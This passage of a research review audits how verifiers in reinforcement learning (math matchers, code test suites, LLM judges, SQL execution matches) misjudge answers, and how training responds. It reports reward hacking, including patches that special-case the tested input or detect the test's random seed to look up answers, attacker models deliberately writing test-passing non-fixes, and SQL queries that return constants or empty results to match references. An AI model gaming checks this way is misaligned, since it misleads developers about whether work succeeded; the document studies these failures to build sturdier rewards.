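Other audits of mathematics checkers find the same one-sided errors. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based matchers on questions from four training sets. GPT-4o labelled 8,000 answers, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers that the matchers accepted were right, but the matchers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and up to 22% on the most difficult set. On general science questions they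 rejected more than 40% of right answers, partly because fixed rules handle units badly and may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests verifiers without labels, using rewrites of correct answers that keep their mathematical meaning by construction, so every rejection is an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, four widely used set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two of the set-ups were the same library configured differently, and they disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions as the test, so a set-up that accepts 53.8% here would not necessarily reject 46% of right answers in training.

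Gupta and Joshi report that wrong rejections also cluster by question. In one study, a matcher's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight rollouts for the same prompt, although the difficulty of the prompts may explain part of this. When a matcher rejects every right answer in a group, no answer earns a reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from the question.

### Test suites for code

Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. HumanEval is a benchmark of short Python functions. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by up to 19 to 29%, depending on the number of attempts allowed. MBPP averages only 3.1 tests per task, and an extended suite, MBPP+, adds about 105. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extra tests rejected.

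*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones during a training run, and confirmed only 47.6% of them as wrong. The extended suite also has faults, including some incorrect tests and reference solutions, so an audit that treats it as the truth will overstate the original suite's errors.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) is the most careful audit for larger programs. It covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A language model was given the bug report, the tests and usually part of the correct fix, and tried to write a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the results differed.

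| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, correct fix hidden (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because a patch that differs from the correct fix only on unmentioned inputs may be a valid alternative. Other papers still quote 25 to 28.5% from the audit's first version, which covered SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks. Rajan later found that the "wrong" patches for three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks he had called hackable were the correct fix. He now counts between 2 and 4 of 16 R2E-Gym tasks as hackable.

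These figures measure how many tasks have a hole that a determined attacker can find, not how often an ordinary wrong patch passes. Rajan came closer to measuring how often wrong patches pass by examining 873 patches that had passed their tests and that other developers had used to train a coding model. About 6.9% were wrong fixes, though the share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which language model reviewed them, and no person labelled any of the cases. One wrong patch made an exception for the exact position in a nested data structure that the test checked. Another checked for the random seed used in the test and looked up the expected answers in a table.

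Newer benchmarks vary widely in how often their tests accept wrong patches. Rajan found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, but on only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1. The SWE-bench Pro V2 result came even though its maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark. Test suites can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These tasks are a clear exception to the pattern that tests err by accepting wrong solutions, though they are not typical of the benchmark.

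### LLM judges

LLM judges sometimes accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment that replaced the answer with a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. All four models date from 2024. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of these answers than smaller ones.

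Most audits of more recent judges cover tasks outside mathematics. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gave seven models a full court decision and a claim about it. Six were more than 90% accurate, but the error rate depended on the type of false claim. GLM-4.7 accepted 1.2% of claims that the decision contradicted, but 9.6% of claims that it didn't mention.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort on legal citations. In one dataset, the model accepted 40.2% of the wrong citations and rejected 13.1% of the correct ones. In another, the figures were 18.0% and 14.4%. J was therefore about 0.47 and 0.68, far higher than for the judge on MATH-500 but well below a perfect checker's 1. Telling models to base their verdict on the cited page made them reject more wrong citations, but also more correct ones.

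Some judges reject too many correct answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had seven models check whether answers relied on document clauses that were still in force. Of 42 correct answers, the most lenient model flagged 2 and the strictest flagged 37. Gupta and Joshi also mention AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Judges generally lean towards accepting answers, but a developer can't assume that a particular model will do so on a particular task.

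Judges are also worse at spotting the mistakes of strong models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, two frontier models judging MBPP programs were weak at recognizing their own wrong programs that had passed the original tests. Even the best result was far below the same judge's score on a weaker model's mistakes. The test was exploratory and used only two models, but it matters for training because the policy's mistakes may become harder to spot as the policy improves.

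Using several judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. To see how this can happen, suppose that the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation ρ. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

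Nine judges with a correlation of about 0.44 are equivalent to only two independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the equivalent number above 2.3. In the same study, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve.

### Where the errors come from

Some reference answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are incorrect, and that one audit found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions used to train models to write SQL. Rajan found 15 patches that followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did.

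Other errors come from extraction, when the matcher has to find the final answer in a page of working and convert it to a standard form before comparing it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. In Xin's audit, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one default configuration's failures on the kinds of answer it is meant to support. These errors take little work to fix once someone has looked for them.

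Thin tests are harder to fix, and asking a language model to write more tests can replace false positives with false negatives. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches he had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Some imported a module from the wrong path or asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

An LLM judge was also unreliable for checking the new tests. Rajan ran 61 tests that the judge had labeled as able to block a wrong patch, and 30 of them didn't work. Fourteen rejected both the wrong patch and the correct fix, and 16 let the wrong patch through. He recommends running every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch, which would have caught all 30.

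Some checkers written by models are more accurate. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that check counterexamples to mathematical statements, for instance in group theory. One author, who has graduate training in the field, independently judged 177 answers that these programs had accepted or rejected. None of the errors came from a faulty checker. These checkers probably did better because the conditions for a counterexample are precise, whereas a bug report leaves much of the intended behaviour unstated.

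This fits Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion about error direction, drawn from their 58 studies: the direction depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a matcher, a test suite or a judge. Matchers compare the form of an answer, so they tend to reject unfamiliar forms. Test suites sample a program's behaviour and miss whatever they don't sample. Because the studies use different models and standards of correctness, Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects but not their size.

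### Why the rates change during training

An audit's error rates apply only to the answers it covered, and a policy keeps producing new answers during training. Huang and colleagues found that their matchers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. In Rajan's audit, the same 49 test suites appeared more than twice as leaky when a newer model attacked them.

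Gupta and Joshi describe a similar effect for a judge that works without reference answers. The share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The judge also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. These tests involved no reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet directly measured how much the error rates of checkers with reference answers change during training.

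Audits also don't show how easily a policy can learn to trigger an error. Huang and colleagues found that some judges with better scores on fixed answers were easier to exploit in training. But in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, an audit of test suites using 16 answers per task from the untrained model predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code.

Some problems don't appear as grading errors. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement learning run, describes how the developers audited their training environments beforehand but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. In SWE-Gym, a public set of coding tasks, the correct fix was available in the project's version history. A policy that copies it submits a correct patch, so the tests correctly pass it, but the policy hasn't learned to fix the bug.

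## Training experiments with SQL

Most lists of tasks that suit RLVR put database queries first, because the checker seems to need no judgment. The checker runs the policy's query and a stored reference query on the same database and gives a reward, called an execution-match reward, if the results match. Training experiments with this reward can show whether the checker's mistakes change what a policy learns, which audits of fixed answers can't show.

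### Comparing two results

The answer to the medal question is a single number, but most queries return a table, and two tables can match in several ways. Suppose a question asks which countries won a medal in 2004, and the reference query returns France and Japan, in that order.

| Policy's result | Compared as sets | Compared as multisets | Compared as ordered lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, France | match | match | no match |
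| France, France, Japan | match | no match | no match |

A set comparison ignores both order and repetition. A multiset comparison counts repeated rows, and a list comparison also requires the same order.

BIRD, the benchmark that supplies the training questions for most of the experiments below, has 9,428 training pairs of a question and a reference query, over about 70 databases. It compares query results as sets, so a query that omits DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicates, usually gets the full reward. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts repeated rows, but it ignores the order of columns, which rarely matters to the person asking.

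No single way of comparing query results suits every question, so Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, label each training question with the comparison it needs. Most results are compared as sets, but a request for the top five products in descending order needs a comparison of ordered lists. For a question that asks for "any two papers" by an author, they rewrote the reference query to return all of the author's papers, and the checker accepts any two of them.

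### Full reward or partial credit

An execution-match reward is all or nothing, so a query with one wrong filter scores the same as a nonsensical one. Developers disagree about whether to give partial credit.

*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly binary reward. A query gets 1 if its result matches, 0.1 if it runs but returns something else, and 0 if it doesn't run. The 0.1 has little effect when the group contains a correct query. With one correct query, five that run and two that crash, GRPO's formula gives advantages of +2.62, −0.28 and −0.60. But if no query is correct, and four run while four crash, the advantages are +1 and −1. The small bonus therefore gives the policy a strong incentive to write valid SQL on questions it can't yet answer.

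Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, add up six rewards. Besides the execution match, they reward:

- valid syntax
- the expected answer format
- use of the same tables and columns as the reference query
- overlap with the reference query in pairs of adjacent tokens
- an LLM judge's opinion of queries whose results don't match.

Each of the two overlap scores is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both queries together. If each query uses three columns and they share two, the score is 2/4. The weights prevent a wrong query from earning more than a correct one. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system named SQL-R1 that uses a smaller mixture of rewards, one each for format, successful execution, the right result and length.

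Pourreza and colleagues argue that a binary reward is too sparse, because it can't distinguish a nearly correct query from a completely wrong one. Yao and colleagues reply that detailed rewards encourage reward hacking. They report that finer rewards in their trials led to "lazy" behaviour, in which the model produced queries that earned easy partial credit instead of correct ones, but they give no figures. The ranking guarantee in *Reasoning-SQL* doesn't rule this out. It has no effect when every query in a group is wrong, and the update then favours the wrong query that most resembles the reference.

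Yao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.8% on BIRD's test set, the highest score on the single-model leaderboard at the time, and their 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.5%. Pourreza and colleagues reached 72.78% with a model inside a larger pipeline, and say that partial rewards worked better than rewarding execution accuracy alone. These scores don't show which approach to rewards is better, because the systems also differ in starting model, data and prompt. In one comparison, Yao and colleagues changed only the prompt, and accuracy on BIRD's development set rose from 67.9% to 70.5%. That increase is larger than the gap between the 71.8% and 72.78% scores.

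Papicchio and colleagues compared the rewards directly, with everything else fixed. Their partial reward looks only at the result table. It measures what share of the returned cells belong there, what share of the correct cells came back, and whether the number of rows is right. A query that returns the right column plus a superfluous one gets 0.5 for the first measure and 1 for the second, where an execution match would give 0. Accuracy on BIRD's development set was:

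| Model (Qwen2.5-Coder) | Before training | Execution match | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 38.2% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| 3B, after supervised fine-tuning | 46.0% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 49.4% | 51.6% | 53.7% |

Partial credit scores higher in three rows and ties in one. But the first two gaps are only about 23 and 14 questions out of roughly 1,530, and the runs used one random seed, so another seed could plausibly reverse them. The choice between the two rewards matters far less here than whether the model is trained at all. A later version of *Think2SQL*, which uses the newer Qwen3 models, reports that smaller models need the denser reward, while larger ones do well with a sparse one. That would explain some of the disagreement, since a stronger model produces more groups with at least one correct query.

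*TRUST-SQL* (2026) tested a bonus for identifying the right tables and columns when the model has to discover the database's structure itself. Giving the bonus only when the final query was also correct mattered more than how finely the bonus was graded. This condition keeps the model from earning partial credit for wrong answers, but it doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards, because the bonus can't help a group in which every query fails.

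### Errors in the reference queries

All the reward schemes above rely on the reference query being right. Zhu and Choi checked about 2,500 items drawn at random from BIRD's training set and found at least one error in 61.1% of them. They corrected 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes that BIRD attaches to questions to explain domain terms. They dropped another 1.5% of the items because the database could not answer them.

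One question asked how many male users had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query counted tweets instead of users and looked for more than 10 likes. Another asked for the movies with the most ratings, and its query returned only one title even if several tied. Zhu and Choi sent a corrected query back for revision if it returned the same result as the original. So on roughly half of the items, the original checker would have marked a correct query wrong, at least under a strict comparison.

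Earlier teams had filtered BIRD, but more lightly. Yao and colleagues removed about 1,400 items whose reference queries returned nothing or took more than five seconds. A model can cheat when the reference result is empty, because any query that returns nothing will match it. Pourreza and colleagues removed the roughly 1,400 items that two language models both flagged as wrong. Each filter removed about 15% of the data, which suggests that most of the errors remained.

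Experts are still needed here, even with automatic review. Zhu and Choi first ran a reviewer based on OpenAI's o3, which could execute queries to check possible errors. About 91% of the errors it flagged were real, but it found only 24.5% of all errors. SQL experts then examined each item before reading the model's report, and a second expert repeated the work. Of the first-round corrections, 16.2% failed this second check, and some items took four rounds.

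Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, on the original and on the corrected data. They used CISPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates differently, with groups of 16 rollouts. They tested on 498 BIRD questions with corrected reference queries. One version of the test also corrects the questions and notes, while the other leaves them unchanged. The figures below are calculated from the final scores and differences they report, rounded to whole points.

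| Kimi-K2.6 | Noisy questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81% | 85% |
| Trained on original BIRD, adjusted reward | 74% | 80% |
| Trained on corrected items, execution match only | 89% | 90% |
| Trained on corrected items, adjusted reward | 91% | 94% |

Training on the original data made the model worse than no training, although that dataset was 3.8 times as large as the corrected one. Correcting the data raised scores by 17 and 14 points in the fair comparison, between the second and fourth rows, which use the same reward (described below).

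The fall below the starting point fits the theory, since J is negative for a question with a wrong reference, so training strengthens the annotator's mistake. Zhu and Choi saw this with duplicates. A model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that require it.

Part of the gain could come from learning the correctors' conventions, such as those for ties and missing values, since Zhu and Choi also worked on the corrected test set. But conventions can't account for all of it, because the corrected data also helped on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark from a different group. When they trained another model, Qwen3-235B, with a plain execution match, the corrected data gave advantages of 12 and 14 points on two versions of that benchmark.

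### Right results from wrong queries

Even when the reference query is correct, a wrong query can return the right result by luck and be rewarded. In one of Zhu and Choi's cases, the reference query averages a customer's order totals, while the policy's query averages the prices of individual items. The two results agree because each of that customer's orders contains a single item.

To find such cases, they used VeriEQL, a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. They limited the search to databases with at most two rows per table. One order with two items is enough to make the two averages differ. Finding such a database proves that the queries aren't equivalent, but queries that pass the search may still differ on larger databases.

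In a pilot run of 300 training steps on Kimi-K2.6, VeriEQL refuted between 28.8% and 38.4% of the rewarded queries, with an average of 32.8%. The share didn't fall as the model improved. Zhu and Choi call this a false positive rate, but its denominator is the number of rewarded queries rather than the number of wrong ones.

The 32.8% could be too high or too low. VeriEQL may construct a database that could never occur in practice, for example with a missing value in a column that is always filled, and then refute a query that is right on any realistic data. On the other hand, it passes every query that it can't analyse within 30 seconds or that uses an unsupported feature.

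Because the verifier is fallible, Zhu and Choi only reduce the reward for a query it refutes:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid final answer | −1 |
| Result doesn't match | 0 |
| Result matches, VeriEQL finds a difference | 0.8 |
| Result matches, VeriEQL finds none or can't decide | 1 |

A score of 0.8 still counts as a success in a group where most queries fail. When every query in the group returns the right result, the only signal is the difference between 0.8 and 1, which favours the queries that passed the check.

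Their second adjustment concerns BIRD's explanatory notes. One note defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model used its own threshold of less than 5. In a pilot, 8 of 33 failures came from ignoring a note in this way. Zhu and Choi told the model to write out what each note requires by its second turn, and to check its final query against each note before answering. Omitting either passage carries a penalty of 0.1. The program that applies the penalties checks only for fixed wording in these passages, so a model could avoid them by including that wording without actually consulting the notes. The model seems not to have done this, since only 1 of 23 failures in a second pilot came from an ignored note.

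Together the two adjustments added 2.8 points with noisy questions and 3.8 with corrected ones. The finished system, which Zhu and Choi call ReViSQL-BIRD, scored 93.8% on the corrected questions with a single answer each. On the noisy questions it scored 91.4%, or 93.0% when it generated 16 queries per question and used the most common result. All three results are statistically compatible with the reported human score on BIRD of 92.96%.

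The term "human-level" needs some care because the human score comes from BIRD's own test set, which has different questions. The final accuracy of 93.8% is also based on running each query on one database and comparing the results as sets, so queries that return the right results by luck count as correct, as they did in training.

### Hidden databases

Another way to expose lucky queries is to run them on more than one database. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked, "How many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025?" The model's query counted distinct orders instead of customers. In the visible database, ten customers had placed one order each, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. In a hidden copy, ten customers had placed one order each and two others had placed five between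 them. The correct answer was 12, but the query returned 15.

A program generates these copies of the database, making one kind of change at a time. Some changes alter the correct answer. Adding new customers, for instance, catches a query that hard-codes the number 10. Other changes keep the correct answer the same but add rows that expose a particular bug. If an existing customer places a second order, there are still 10 customers but now 11 orders, which exposes a query that counts orders instead of customers. The strict form of the reward requires a match on the original database and on every copy.

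Before training, Rai and colleagues audited the reward on 1,302 questions about an artificial retail business. They graded 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 queries with realistic bugs, and 2,839 queries designed to cheat by stating the answer as a constant, returning nothing, or selecting rows by ID number.

| Comparison | Databases | Buggy queries paid in full | Cheats paid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
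| Set | original only | 37.5% | 54.1% |
| Multiset | original only | 29.5% | 54.1% |
| Set | original and two hidden copies | 27.2% | 1.9% |
| Multiset | original and two hidden copies | 16.8% | 1.9% |

None of the four rejected a correct query. Most of the buggy queries that passed had bugs that the randomly chosen copies didn't touch. When Rai and colleagues chose copies with the known bugs in mind, the share fell to 1.5%, but a developer doesn't know the bugs in advance.

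With 50 customers in the database, 29.2% of the buggy queries passed, but with 500 only 0.8% did. A larger database is therefore an easy way to catch accidental errors, but it doesn't prevent cheating, because a query that states the answer as a constant passes on a database of any size. The partial-credit schemes tested made things worse, giving buggy queries an average reward of about 0.65, compared with 0.30 for the plain multiset match.

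Training with the better reward didn't produce a better model. Rai and colleagues ran GRPO for 60 steps on a model with 3.35 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each reward. The hidden-database runs used a milder form of the reward, based on the share of copies matched. The table shows accuracy on new questions, counting a query as correct only if it was right on five databases. The model scored 9.4% before GRPO.

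| Seed | One database | Hidden databases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 |
| Average | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 |

With variation between seeds included, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −13.7 to +7.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show which reward is better. On Spider, an older public benchmark, the hidden databases were 1.6 points ahead, though one seed again showed the opposite. On the retail questions, running only seed 1 would have suggested a small success, and running only seed 2 a clear failure. Given this much variation, the gaps of one or two points that Papicchio and colleagues found between rewards seem unreliable.

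### Why so few passes were lucky

This experiment offered few opportunities for the two rewards to differ. On the training questions, 84% to 88% of the rollouts matched on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of those matches were lucky. Most groups also had uniform rewards. In one run, only 28 of 240 groups produced any advantage, and 26 of those would have done so with the ordinary reward.

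This seems to conflict with Zhu and Choi's 32.8%, but Rai and colleagues' own figures vary just as widely with the questions:

| Queries that matched on one database | Share that were lucky |
|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues, main training questions | 5–8% |
| Rai and colleagues, new test questions, before GRPO | about 35% |
| Rai and colleagues, 36 hard training questions, before GRPO | 89% |
| Zhu and Choi, BIRD training questions | 32.8% |

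The second row follows from their test results, where 14.5% of the queries matched on the original database but only 9.4% matched on all five, so about a third of the matches were by chance. The training questions were easy for the model, which had already learned most of the question types from examples. When nearly every query is right, few wrong ones can match by chance, as the theory also predicts.

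Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K2.6 was already a strong model. The detectors also differ. VeriEQL searches for any small database on which two queries give different results, while Rai and colleagues use a few realistic ones. Their test databases caught only 54 of 103 buggy queries that the original database had missed. The true share of lucky queries on BIRD may therefore be below 32.8%, and the share in Rai and colleagues' training may be above 8%.

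On the hard questions, lucky queries rose from 59% to 73% of all rollouts during training with the one-database reward, but stayed near 53% with the hidden databases. This would be expected if the policy learns the bugs that the checker rewards, but there was only one run per reward. Training with the hidden databases still didn't improve accuracy on new questions.

Deliberate cheating was rarer. Rai and colleagues read 48 wrong attempts and found that all were honest mistakes. They also trained a model that had learned to read answers from a leftover table of saved reports, and GRPO removed the habit even with the one-database reward. Reading the table earned an average reward of 0.65, because the saved answer was sometimes not the one required, while honest queries earned 0.88, so training favored honest queries.

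### Errors that leave the result unchanged

Hidden databases help only if the wrong query returns a wrong result on at least one of them. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that leave the result correct. In its example, the question is "How many female students are enrolled?" The reference query reads only the students table, while the policy's query also joins the enrolments and courses tables unnecessarily. Both return the same count and earn the same reward, though the policy's query is slower and more likely to break when somebody changes the database.

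They measure how strongly a reward reacts to a type of error by comparing average rewards:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error absent}]\,\big|$$

The theorem covers the case where the sensitivity is zero, so queries with and without the error have the same average reward. Training subtracts a common baseline from both, so their average advantage is also the same, and the update does not systematically discourage the error. The error can still become more or less frequent by chance, or because it tends to occur with something that does affect the reward.

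The second exception is broader than it sounds, because the sensitivity is zero only if queries with the redundant join are right exactly as often as those without it. If a policy adds unnecessary joins mainly to queries that contain other mistakes, those queries will fail more often and training will indirectly discourage the joins. If it adds them mainly to queries that are otherwise thorough, training may encourage them.

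The example also depends on the database's rules. If a student can take two courses, the extra join counts her twice, and a copy containing such a student would expose the mistake. If the rules allow only one course per student, the two queries return the same result on every possible database.

Nair and colleagues studied training in a simulation and did not train a language model. Their simulated policy has two probabilities, which start at 30% for a wrong filter and 20% for a bad join. When bad joins never affected the result, 2,000 steps of GRPO with an execution-match reward cut wrong filters to 0.4% but left bad joins at 20%. A reward that also penalized bad joins eliminated them, even when the detector made frequent mistakes. Because the two errors occur independently in the simulation, it confirms the theorem's arithmetic but can't show how often they are independent in a real model.

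A developer who only wants correct answers can ignore a join that never changes any result, but speed and readability have to be rewarded separately if they matter.

### What the automatic check depends on

Even with sound reference queries and varied databases, a question can have more than one reasonable answer. Zhu and Choi examined 64 cases in which their finished system's most common wrong query disagreed with the reference, and attributed 44 of them (69%) to ambiguous questions. "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or the county of Fresno. "Single-bonded molecules" could mean molecules with at least one single bond or with only single bonds. Zhu and Choi were classifying their own system's failures, so they may have been generous, but these examples are hard to dispute.

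When a question has two readings, an execution match accepts only one, so training on such questions teaches the policy to guess which one the annotator meant. These questions fail OpenAI's test for suitable tasks because two experts working separately could return different results. "SQL" is therefore too broad a category for the rule, which should include the medal question but exclude a question about Fresno schools until somebody specifies which Fresno.

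A program can grade millions of queries without supervision, but the accuracy of its rewards depends on people first getting the reference query, the data in the database and the wording of the question right. Zhu and Choi's results suggest that a team with a limited budget would gain more from paying experts to correct a few thousand items than from collecting more items or designing a more elaborate reward.

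## Training experiments with code

As with SQL, the checker for code runs what the policy wrote and compares the result with a stored one. Unlike a query, which only reads a database, a program can run forever, delete files or alter the tests used to judge it. The tests also cover only a few of the inputs the program might receive. Training experiments show that some of these weaknesses do little harm and others ruin the policy.

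### From a program to a reward

The checker extracts the code from the policy's answer and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or hostile program can't damage anything else. A time limit stops programs that never finish. The checker then compares the program's outputs with the expected ones.

The developer may show the policy some tests and hide others. Visible tests clarify what the task requires, but the policy can copy their expected outputs into its program, which it can't do with hidden tests.

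The developer also has to decide what a partly working program earns. Take the earlier task of returning the median of a list, with its two tests, [3, 1, 2] and [4, 1, 3, 2]. Suppose that one of eight programs is right, three sort the list but return the lower of two middle values, and four don't sort at all. GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

| Programs | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Reward for share of tests passed |
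|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 2 of 2 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| 3 that return the lower middle value | 1 of 2 | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| 4 that don't sort | 0 of 2 | −0.38 | −0.90 |

The share-of-tests reward makes the three half-right programs more likely, even though the group contains a correct one. Partial credit helps when no program in a group is fully correct, because the policy still learns to sort. But a function that returns 2 for every list also passes one of the two tests, so it gets the same reward as a real attempt at sorting with one bug.

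### What the training gains

Plesner and colleagues set the reward to the share of each problem's three tests that the model's code passed. In their runs without added noise, Qwen3 8B's average score on the validation problems rose from 0.487 to 0.884 by the last common checkpoint, and GLM4 9B's rose from 0.609 to 0.884. Each run took about 64 hours on one H100 GPU.

Part of that gain may come from better formatting, because an answer without a properly marked code block scores −0.25. Qwen3 8B peaked at 81.4% on a stricter measure, the share of single attempts that pass all three tests.

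Correct tests don't guarantee steady improvement either. With no noise in its rewards, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 after roughly 60 steps and fell to 0.505 by its last checkpoint. A developer who keeps only the final model can lose much of the gain from training.

### Training on a leaky test suite

The audits above found that MBPP's original tests accept many programs that the larger MBPP+ suite rejects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, examines whether training with the original tests as the reward produces a worse model.

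Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one set of runs and programs that passed the extra tests from MBPP+ instead in the other. The two sets were otherwise identical, using GRPO with groups of eight, no KL penalty, 400 steps and the same five random seeds. Before seeing any results, Zhang also fixed the main comparison, in which the original tests would count as harmless if using them lowered accuracy on new tasks by less than 1.5 points.

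On 292 new tasks, all scored with extra tests, the runs trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than the runs trained on the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74, so the result met the threshold. During training, the runs with the original tests had collected 8.37 points more reward, and a developer who looked only at the training log would conclude that they had gone better.

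That threshold was generous because the gains from training were so small. Both sets of runs improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The interval only just excludes a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the average gain.

According to the audits above, just under half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. This estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 36% to 61%. It started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more programs that had failed for other reasons, such as time limits or inputs that the task didn't allow.

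A rough calculation using the theory above suggests that the small loss is about what one should expect. Around 60% of the programs passed the original tests, and about 15% of those failed the extra ones. If just under half of the programs that failed only the extra tests were truly wrong, then about 4 in every 100 programs were wrong but rewarded. Counting the 40 that failed the original tests as wrong too, the original tests accepted about a tenth of all wrong programs. J is then about 0.9, so learning should be about a tenth slower, which would reduce a two-point gain by 0.2 points. The close match is partly luck, because the interval is wide, and the calculation ignores that the errors fall on particular tasks.

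The rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were spread very unevenly across tasks. The earlier audit of the untrained model's answers had flagged 77 tasks on which the original tests accepted an answer that the extra tests rejected. On these tasks, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these failures.

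### Why the wrong programs didn't spread

On the leakiest tasks J can be negative, so training should have made wrong programs more common. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong programs. But wrong programs stayed near 15% of those rewarded from the first quarter of training to the last.

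The errors seem to be ordinary mistakes that the model already made before training and that the tests failed to catch. Zhang sampled programs from untrained models on 11 tasks with recurring errors. On 9 of the tasks, the accepted programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often before training as after it. On the task with the most persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

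Another possible reason is that 400 steps were too few to shift a small model's behaviour either way. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models of similar size and got broadly similar results. Zhang later ran both for 800 steps, and the share of groups in which only faulty programs passed didn't grow. However, the test was weak for one of these models and would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not.

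These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing very short functions, and the longer runs reused the same 250 tasks. There is a hint of damage on the 47 new MBPP tasks whose original tests were leaky, where the runs trained on the extra tests finished 1.6 points ahead. However, Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and one of the other models showed a gap of 1.4 points in the opposite direction. The experiment is good evidence that a mildly leaky suite does limited harm in a short run, but it provides little evidence about a large model that trains for weeks on whole software projects.

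### Tests that accept slow programs

Better tests did seem to matter in an experiment with harder problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied programming contests, where a solution must be fast as well as correct. One example asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root and adds up the distances. On a random tree with 100,000 nodes, this takes around a million additions, because most nodes lie close to the root. On a tree that forms a single chain, it takes about 5 billion, and the program runs out of time. Random tests would almost never include such a chain.

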